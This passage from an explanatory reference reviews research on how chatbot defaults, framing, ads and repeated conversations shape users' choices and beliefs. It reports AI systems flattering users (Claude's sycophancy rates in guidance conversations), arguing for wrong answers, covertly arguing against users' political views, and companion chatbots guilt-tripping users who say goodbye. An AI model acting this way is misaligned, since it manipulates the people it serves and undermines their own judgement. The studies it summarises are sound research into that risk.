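Sticking with a default can leave users worse off. In a simulation based on the experiment, making Bing the default in every browser raised its share by 39 percentage points but cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people kept using a search engine they liked less. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later avoided almost all of that loss while still cutting Google's share by 15 points.

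These participants were paid to make the change themselves, so they knew about it. If an assistant set a default without telling users, more of them might stay with it because fewer would notice, or more might leave once they found out.

*Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment that comes closer to a default set by someone else than Allcott and colleagues' study, in which participants changed a setting by hand on a computer. Some iPhone users would run a shortcut that automatically makes DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, their default. Others would choose from a list, with Google last for some and missing for others. The plan includes fifteen groups across phones and computers, and a second phase after a delay to test whether any change lasts. It dates from September 2025, when the researchers were still collecting data, so it contains no results.

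The employees in Madrian and Shea's study were also slow to change their retirement contributions. But the default's effect on enrolment shrinks over time, because workers without automatic enrolment gradually sign up by themselves. Among those hired before automatic enrolment began, participation rose by 12 percentage points over roughly another year. Employees can also change their contributions, or leave the company and withdraw the money, so a large rise in enrolment doesn't guarantee an equally large rise in savings at retirement.

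### Trust over several conversations

If people treat defaults and recommendations as advice, the assistant's past accuracy should affect how much they follow both. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers gave the model a simple instruction to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to make things up.

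In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Only some students found out the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's own answer.

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had been unsure about. In the third, the student had already answered it correctly with about 95% confidence, so the model was arguing for a wrong answer. Some students in this experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line message naming the assigned answer. The table shows how many students switched to the AI's answer in the last round.

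| Last question and form of advice | Told the right answers? | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Confident and correct, one line | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Confident and correct, one line | No | 19% | 16% |

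Students who learned the right answers relied much less on a model that kept getting things wrong. Without that information, the model's record made no clear difference in any comparison, and the 10-point gap in the fourth row could be chance. Even with feedback, 61% of the unsure students followed a model that had been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

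The one-line message, which only names an answer, is the simplest influence in the study. Across all conditions, it led 17% of students who had been confident in a correct answer to give it up, compared with 42% for a conversation that argued for an answer. By the study's formula for random switching, only 2% or 3% of these students would have switched anyway, so naming an answer was enough to mislead some of them.

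Users of a real assistant get useful feedback on some decisions but not others. A shopper soon finds out that a coffee tastes bad, but rarely learns whether the laptop they didn't buy would have served them better. The experiment's conversations lasted only about a minute each and took place in one sitting, so it can't show the effects of months of use.

Studies over several sessions suggest that people tend to think more highly of a chatbot the more they use it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found the chatbot more competent and useful from one session to the next, felt closer to it, and told it more about themselves. This happened with every version of the chatbot, so it seems to come from repeated use more than from any particular feature.

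La Nación's *Confidentes accidentales* describes an experiment by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day for a month. The share who would rather tell their problems to an AI than to a person rose by almost 12 percentage points among those who discussed personal topics, but barely changed among those who discussed impersonal ones. This appears to be the experiment in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), in which the researchers assigned the topics at random. If so, the kind of conversation caused the difference, and people came to prefer confiding in the AI without hearing an argument for doing so.

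How an AI behaves also matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic AI, which flatters its users and agrees with them, with a neutral one and one that challenged them. The main experiment divided 1,400 Americans among these three AIs and a group without AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The main result was that the sycophantic AI made interacting with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying.

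These studies measured feelings about AI and people, not purchases. They suggest that someone who has used an assistant for months may see its defaults as better advice than a first-time user would. If so, single-session experiments could understate the effect of defaults, but none of these studies tested that.

### Learning a bias from an AI

People can also pick up a bias from an AI system by repeatedly seeing its answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people called 53% of all the sets sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad.

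The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were so inconsistent. If 53% of the answers are "sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which ones, a model makes the most correct predictions by answering "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training a model on random answers with a slight bias towards "sad", and it classified every set as sad. When they trained a model on accurate answers with the same slight bias, it reproduced the bias without increasing it.

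Another group of people judged 150 sets alone and showed no overall bias. For each of 300 more sets, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and decided whether to change theirs. They switched about a third of the time when the model disagreed with them. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the model's also shifted, from 50.7% sad in the first block of these trials to 61.4% in the last.

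The model only gave its answer, without arguing for it, and this very simple influence built up over a few hundred repetitions. When people saw other people's answers instead, they didn't become more biased. When they saw the model's answers but believed a person had given them, their bias grew, but by less. The effect therefore seems to depend on both the model's stronger bias and people's belief that they are working with an AI.

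Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop. If a developer trained the next model on these users' answers, that model would start with a bias of 11 points instead of 3, and could increase it again. Their face experiment tested one cycle of the loop, from people to a model and back to other people. Later cycles would depend on whether developers train on such answers without checking that they are correct.

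People gave their first answers before seeing the model's answer to the current set, so the drift in those first answers must have carried over from earlier sets. But they always saw another answer from the model afterward, so the drift doesn't show how long the bias would last without the AI. In BIT's experiment, an AI model's help with sunk costs stopped benefiting people as soon as they worked alone on new problems. A habit learned over 300 trials might last longer than the effect of advice on a single problem, or it might correct itself, as the initial bias did when people in the face experiment worked alone.

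Measuring whether an AI's influence lasts requires testing people later without it. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two models that had different moral outlooks, then judged the same dilemmas alone two weeks later. With a sample that size, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large lasting difference between the two groups.

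### How long a change of opinion lasts

In the first of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues directly measured how much of an AI conversation's effect on political opinions lasts. Talking with GPT-4o shifted participants' opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36% and 42% of that immediate effect remained, or 3 to 4 points.

David Rand, one of the paper's senior authors, gave slightly different figures to the news agency AFP. He said that about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). The British figure may refer to the same follow-up.

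These numbers make it possible to estimate how repeated conversations would add up. Suppose 40% of an effect survives a month, or about 4.35 weeks, and that it fades at a constant rate. Then the share that survives one week is:

weekly retention = 0.40^(1 ÷ 4.35) ≈ 0.81

If someone has one equally persuasive conversation a week for eight weeks, the latest one counts in full, the one before it counts for 0.81, the one before that for 0.81², and so on. Just after the eighth conversation, the total is:

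1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81⁷ = (1 − 0.81⁸) ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.3

Eight conversations would therefore have about 4.3 times the effect of one. This figure would be 3.9 if a third of the effect remained after a month, and 4.9 if half remained. Further conversations would add little, because with weekly retention of 0.81 the total levels off at about 5.3, where each new conversation only replaces what has faded since the last one.

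The calculation assumes that every conversation is as persuasive as the first. That is generous, because by the fifth week the AI may be repeating itself, and people who have already changed their minds have less far to move. It also assumes that the effect fades steadily. Opinions might instead change back quickly at first and then hold, as the share of people using Bing did. If each effect dropped to 40% within a week and stayed there, eight conversations would add up to 1 + 7 × 0.4, or 3.8. That is close to 4.3, but the total would keep growing without limit, and would be over 40 after two years of weekly conversations.

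A weekly retention of 81% may also be far too high. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an experiment on how voice conversations affected the party preferences of more than 3,800 Americans. Right afterwards, conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with people. A week later, OpenAI put the effect of the AI conversations at 0.8%. The two figures are in different units, so retention is hard to calculate exactly. But if only a fifth of the effect remained after a week, eight weekly conversations would together have just 1.25 times the effect of one. Party preferences may be harder to change permanently than views on a policy people have hardly thought about.

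### Eight weeks of covert argument

An experiment from November 2026 measured the total effect of repeated use directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used the same chatbot without this behaviour. A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

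Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the estimated effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

With three groups of equal size, the margin of error would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations in either direction, or somewhat less after accounting for people's earlier views. The true covert effect could therefore be zero, but it is unlikely to be much more than 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation. The comparison favours the open conversation if the researchers measured its effect soon afterwards. But even if only 40% of that effect lasted a month, it would still be about four times as large as the covert one.

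If the covert chatbot had given everyone the equivalent of one open conversation a week, the calculation above would predict a shift of 4.3 × 0.36, or about 1.5 standard deviations. The actual shift was about a forty-fifth of that. The chatbot might have argued every week but weakly, with each week's argument shifting attitudes by only 0.008 standard deviations, or 2% of the effect of an open conversation. Or its arguments might have been as persuasive as those in an open conversation but rare, so that only about one user in ten had such an argument shortly before the final survey.

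These explanations differ in how often the policy came up. Most people presumably don't discuss any particular economic policy with a chatbot every week, and the chatbot couldn't argue about it until they raised it. A chatbot that covertly favoured one brand of headphones would also have to wait for the subject to come up, but it would need only one conversation, when its user was about to buy a pair.

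Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Their result supports this conclusion for covert argument about one policy. It doesn't extend to purchases, or to defaults, which don't require the user to raise a subject. It also doesn't extend to advice that people ask for, since someone who asks which pension fund to choose has raised the subject and wants an answer. The experiment tested arguments, so it can't show whether the effect of a change in presentation would wear off or build up.

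### Defaults and anchors that an AI sets week after week

No published experiment seems to have tested an AI system that sets the same default, or mentions the same anchor, over several weeks. One of the closest is *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), which tested for four weeks whether AI-generated videos of people exercising kept them engaged with their own fitness training. Only 15 of the 31 participants were left at the end. Such high dropout makes it hard to tell whether a cue has lost its effect, because the people it bored may be the ones who left.

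Advertising research has a method for separating a cue's continuing effect from the habit it leaves behind. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a "post-period" design from 2015 for measuring how users learn to respond to ads. After the experiment, both groups see the same ads, so any remaining difference must come from what people learned earlier. A grocery assistant could preselect one coffee for half its customers for eight weeks and then stop. Comparing the two groups' purchases during those weeks would show whether the default kept working. If the purchases still differed afterwards, that would show that customers had come to like the coffee or had got into the habit of buying it.

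The search-engine results suggest that preselecting a coffee should keep most of its effect while the box stays ticked, and that some customers should go on choosing that coffee later because they had tried it and liked it. The effects of anchors are harder to predict. Someone who buys coffee every week learns what it costs, so a misleading price should soon stop influencing them. People buy a house or choose a pension fund only a few times in their lives, so they may never learn enough for an anchor to stop working.

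## What records of real chatbot use show

The companies that run chatbots have records of what people ask and how the chatbots answer. Public findings from these records show how often people bring decisions to a chatbot, but not how many of those decisions would have gone differently without it, because everyone in the records used one.

### Conversations that could distort a decision

One study covers 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during a single week in December 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, define someone as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They looked for conversations that could push a user in one of these directions:

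- **Beliefs.** Claude confirms something false or doubtful, such as a user's guess that they have a rare disease.
- **Value judgements.** The user leaves a moral verdict to Claude, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- **Actions.** The user has Claude make a personal decision or write a personal message, such as a text to an ex.

One AI model filtered out conversations where none of this was likely, such as requests for help with code. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe rating for beliefs could mean that Claude had confirmed a delusion in the conversation, and a severe rating for actions meant that the user was handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

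The table combines the rates in Anthropic's summary with the paper's figures for conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened. Signs of harm included users acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted.

| What could be distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
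| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The first three columns measure the potential for harm, which a model judged from the text alone. The rates in the last column are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude. The severe rates could be too high or too low. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but on a four-level scale, mistaking moderate for severe is an error of only one level. Severe ratings are so rare that if the model wrongly gave one for beliefs to just one conversation in 2,600, half of the severe cases in that category would be errors.

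Nobody had told Claude to favour any outcome, so these conversations contain no deliberate changes in presentation, plain instructions or supplied tactics. Users mostly asked for what they got, with questions like "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?". Claude distorted beliefs mainly by agreeing too readily, and rarely by making things up. Drafted messages resemble defaults in that sending one unchanged takes less effort than rewriting it.

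The study has no comparison group. Someone who asks Claude to write a break-up message may have been about to send a similar one anyway, or a worse one. To find out what the draft changed, researchers would have to randomly assign some users to receive a draft and others to be asked what they wanted to say. The analysis also treats each conversation separately, so it can't track a person who comes back every evening about the same relationship.

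### Good ratings and a rising trend

Users can rate Claude's answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, but people who had taken on false beliefs kept giving good ratings. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an assistant hasn't steered them badly.

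Training models to earn high ratings could also make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 prompts written to invite bad advice, choosing the answers it scored highest made little difference to how often the answers were harmful.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase.

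But the trend could come from changes in who gives ratings and why. Suppose 50 out of 100 rated conversations are complaints about mistakes and 5 are potentially harmful. If a better model cuts the complaints to 20, the same 5 conversations make up 7% of the total instead of 5%. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Anthropic says it can't separate these explanations.

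### How often people ask what to do

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping only one conversation per user left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

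By these figures, users ask for guidance on their own money in about one conversation in 150. The count leaves out requests for facts or general opinions, so it probably misses many questions about which laptop or phone is best. Those questions give an assistant just as good a chance to influence a purchase.

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against its answer and 9% when they didn't. In a dispute between partners, Claude gets only the user's account, so that account frames the problem. Describing a policy as already in force similarly changed chatbots' advice about it. Claude's answer may then strengthen a view the user already held.

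About 22% of the people asking for guidance said they had also turned to friends, professionals or other sources. The rest may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

Outside researchers have since had limited access to the same kind of data. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A team at Stanford University found that over half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. This share is far higher than the guidance study's 6% because it includes work done for an employer, while that study counted only personal decisions.

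The Stanford team also found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote. This is more reassuring than users sending drafted messages word for word, but people can direct the work without making the choices within it themselves. In Anthropic's experiment on causal inference, specialists directing an agent chose its preferred option 86% of the time.

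The outside teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams received only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic warns that the results depend on how a question is worded, and that some questions which worked well on a public set of chats gave misleading categories for Claude conversations.

### Defaults and steering in chatbots on the market

These records show how much opportunity a chatbot has to influence decisions, but whether companies use it depends on how they design their products. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) list 37 dark patterns, or designs that steer users against their own interests, in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology. They collected patterns that researchers had described in websites, games and social media, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples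 in current products.

Several are presentation changes of the kind this reference is about:

- **Bad defaults.** Some chatbots use people's conversations to train new models unless they find the setting and switch it off.
- **Reduced friction.** After a long session, ChatGPT has shown a message suggesting a break. The option to keep chatting was a large black button, and the way out was small plain text reading "This was helpful".
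- **Selective framing.** A chatbot stresses some facts and plays down or omits others.

Most of the documented defaults concern data. Joshi and colleagues describe pre-ticked products and hidden add-ons as familiar website tricks, but they give no example of a chatbot adding something to a customer's basket without being asked. They also report no evidence so far of companies timing ads for moments when users are vulnerable, or of chatbots making people pay to keep their saved memories.

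The taxonomy shows that a pattern can occur in a chatbot, but not that it changes what users do. Joshi and colleagues describe the effects on users as hypothetical, and they don't report how many more people kept chatting because of the black button. Some of their examples could be good service. They count it as a dark pattern when ChatGPT and Claude ask for room dimensions after a question about furniture, though a careful human adviser would want to know them too.

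When people tried to say goodbye to companion chatbots such as Replika, the chatbots tried to make them feel guilty or hinted at what they would miss in 37% of cases. In an experiment, these replies increased how much people chatted after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. The replies used emotional pressure, so the experiment provides little evidence about defaults or framing. The increase may also be only a few messages if people otherwise chat very little after saying goodbye.

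### Advertising in major chatbots

Advertising in AI products gives companies a reason to steer purchases, and it has grown quickly. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity began experimenting with ads in 2024, and that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus followed. OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By October, the ads were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

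ChatGPT shows the ads to people on its Free and Go plans but not to those on more expensive plans. OpenAI says it labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT writes. It chooses ads based partly on the current conversation and what the user seems to want. Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* gives the example of someone planning meals for a marathon, who might see an ad for grocery delivery.

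If OpenAI keeps to those rules, its ads rely on placement, which had about a sixth of the effect of active promotion in the experiment with sponsored e-books. Keeping ads out of the answers should therefore matter much more than where they appear on the screen. Outsiders could test whether ads influence the answers by asking the same shopping questions many times on plans with and without ads, then counting how often the advertised brands appear in the answers. The comparison would prove little unless both plans ran the same model.

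Ad formats are moving closer to the conversation. OpenAI has tested ads that appear while ChatGPT prepares an answer (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). Google is adding sponsored results to follow-up questions in AI Mode in the US and promises to label them clearly (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). In September 2026, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries*). It also wants businesses to interact with consumers "in more native ways", according to its announcement (quoted in PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries*).

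A sponsored agent could be much more influential than an ad beside an answer, because it could be instructed to sell the sponsor's products, as the bookselling chatbots were. Customers who know they are talking to a company's agent may discount what it writes, but labels on the sponsored books had no clear effect.

PYMNTS reports that ads in ChatGPT were earning $1 billion a year less than 200 days after they began, so advertisers evidently expect them to work. But an ad doesn't always cause the sale that follows a click, particularly when OpenAI shows the ad to someone already looking for that kind of product.

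### Why AI persuasion hasn't shown up in elections

If AI can persuade people as well as the experiments suggest, its influence might be expected to show in the world by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that it doesn't, and that studies therefore exaggerate what AI persuasion can do. His main evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026:

- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost heavily.
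- One campaign used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of those it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of the people who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.
- If the AI ads had produced a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

He adds that foreign influence campaigns using ChatGPT have mostly failed to find an audience. In OpenAI's first report on these campaigns, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

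In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts the experimental results but thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The AI's arguments cost almost nothing, so most of that money is presumably spent getting people to listen.

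The texting figures fit this explanation well. If the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied each moved 10 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as people did in the most persuasive experiments, the average shift among all targeted voters would be 0.017 × 10, or 0.17 points. No poll could detect a shift that small, so a chatbot could be as persuasive as the experiments suggest without measurably affecting an election.

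The polling argument is much weaker. In *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center found that polls understated the Democrats' margin by about 4 points on average across 27 races, but considered it far too early to name the causes. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026), Strength In Numbers blames most of the error on pollsters' models of who would vote, especially models that relied heavily on whether people had voted before. Another theory is that Democrats were less likely to answer surveys.

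Polls in races like these have typically missed by about 2.8 points since 1998, according to Strength In Numbers. If AI ads had won Republicans an extra point, an error of that size could easily have hidden it. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads, and the polls would already have counted any voters the ads persuaded early. An AI-generated video is still an ad, so we can learn little from its failure about conversations with chatbots.

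Tadepalli limits his claim to political and social media persuasion, and notes that an AI in control of a platform could manipulate its recommendations. An assistant is closer to that position than to a campaign's, because its users have already asked for its help, while a campaign has to interrupt people who didn't ask to hear from it. The difficulty of getting people's attention probably explains much of why eight weeks of covert political argument had so little effect. That result is a good reason to doubt that AI messages are swinging elections, but it is almost no evidence about whether the order in which an assistant lists laptops affects which one people choose.

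### What AI companies could find out

A company that runs a chatbot could measure the effects of presentation directly by changing it at random. It could reverse the order of recommended products or preselect an option for half of its users, and record what each group buys. An online shop's own assistant would be a good place to start, because the shop also sees later orders and returns, and returns would show whether customers regretted their choice.

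Businesses already run experiments like this without AI. Market Business News' *Confirmation prompts can change subscription choices, but add checkout friction* describes one in which an app asked randomly chosen users to confirm their subscription or switch to an annual plan. The prompt raised the share choosing the annual plan by more than 8 percentage points. At a jewellery retailer, a similar prompt raised the share of customers adding a service plan from about 19% to nearly 32%, but more shoppers abandoned their purchase, and revenue fell by $0.64 per visitor. Counting only service plans would have missed these losses, so an experiment with a chatbot should also record who gives up and leaves.

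A company that shows ads in its chatbot could measure their effect by hiding them from a random group of users and comparing what the two groups buy. OpenAI already lets advertisers track some of the purchases that follow an ad, so some of the tracking this would need exists. But Google's advertisers can't see the results of their AI Mode ads separately from those of other search ads, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads* (2026) explains.

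Personal advice is harder to study because people act on it outside the chat. Anthropic has suggested following up with people who asked Claude for guidance, which would show what they did but not whether the wording of the advice made a difference. Measuring that would require varying the wording at random. A company could give each user one of two wordings of the same facts, then ask a month later what they had decided.

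An experiment would need about 24,000 people to reliably detect an effect as small as the average one in the government trials, and ChatGPT has 50,000 times that many users each week. Getting the necessary access would be harder than finding enough people. The outside teams in Anthropic's pilot could count what people had asked for, but they couldn't change what Claude showed anyone or find out what people did afterwards.
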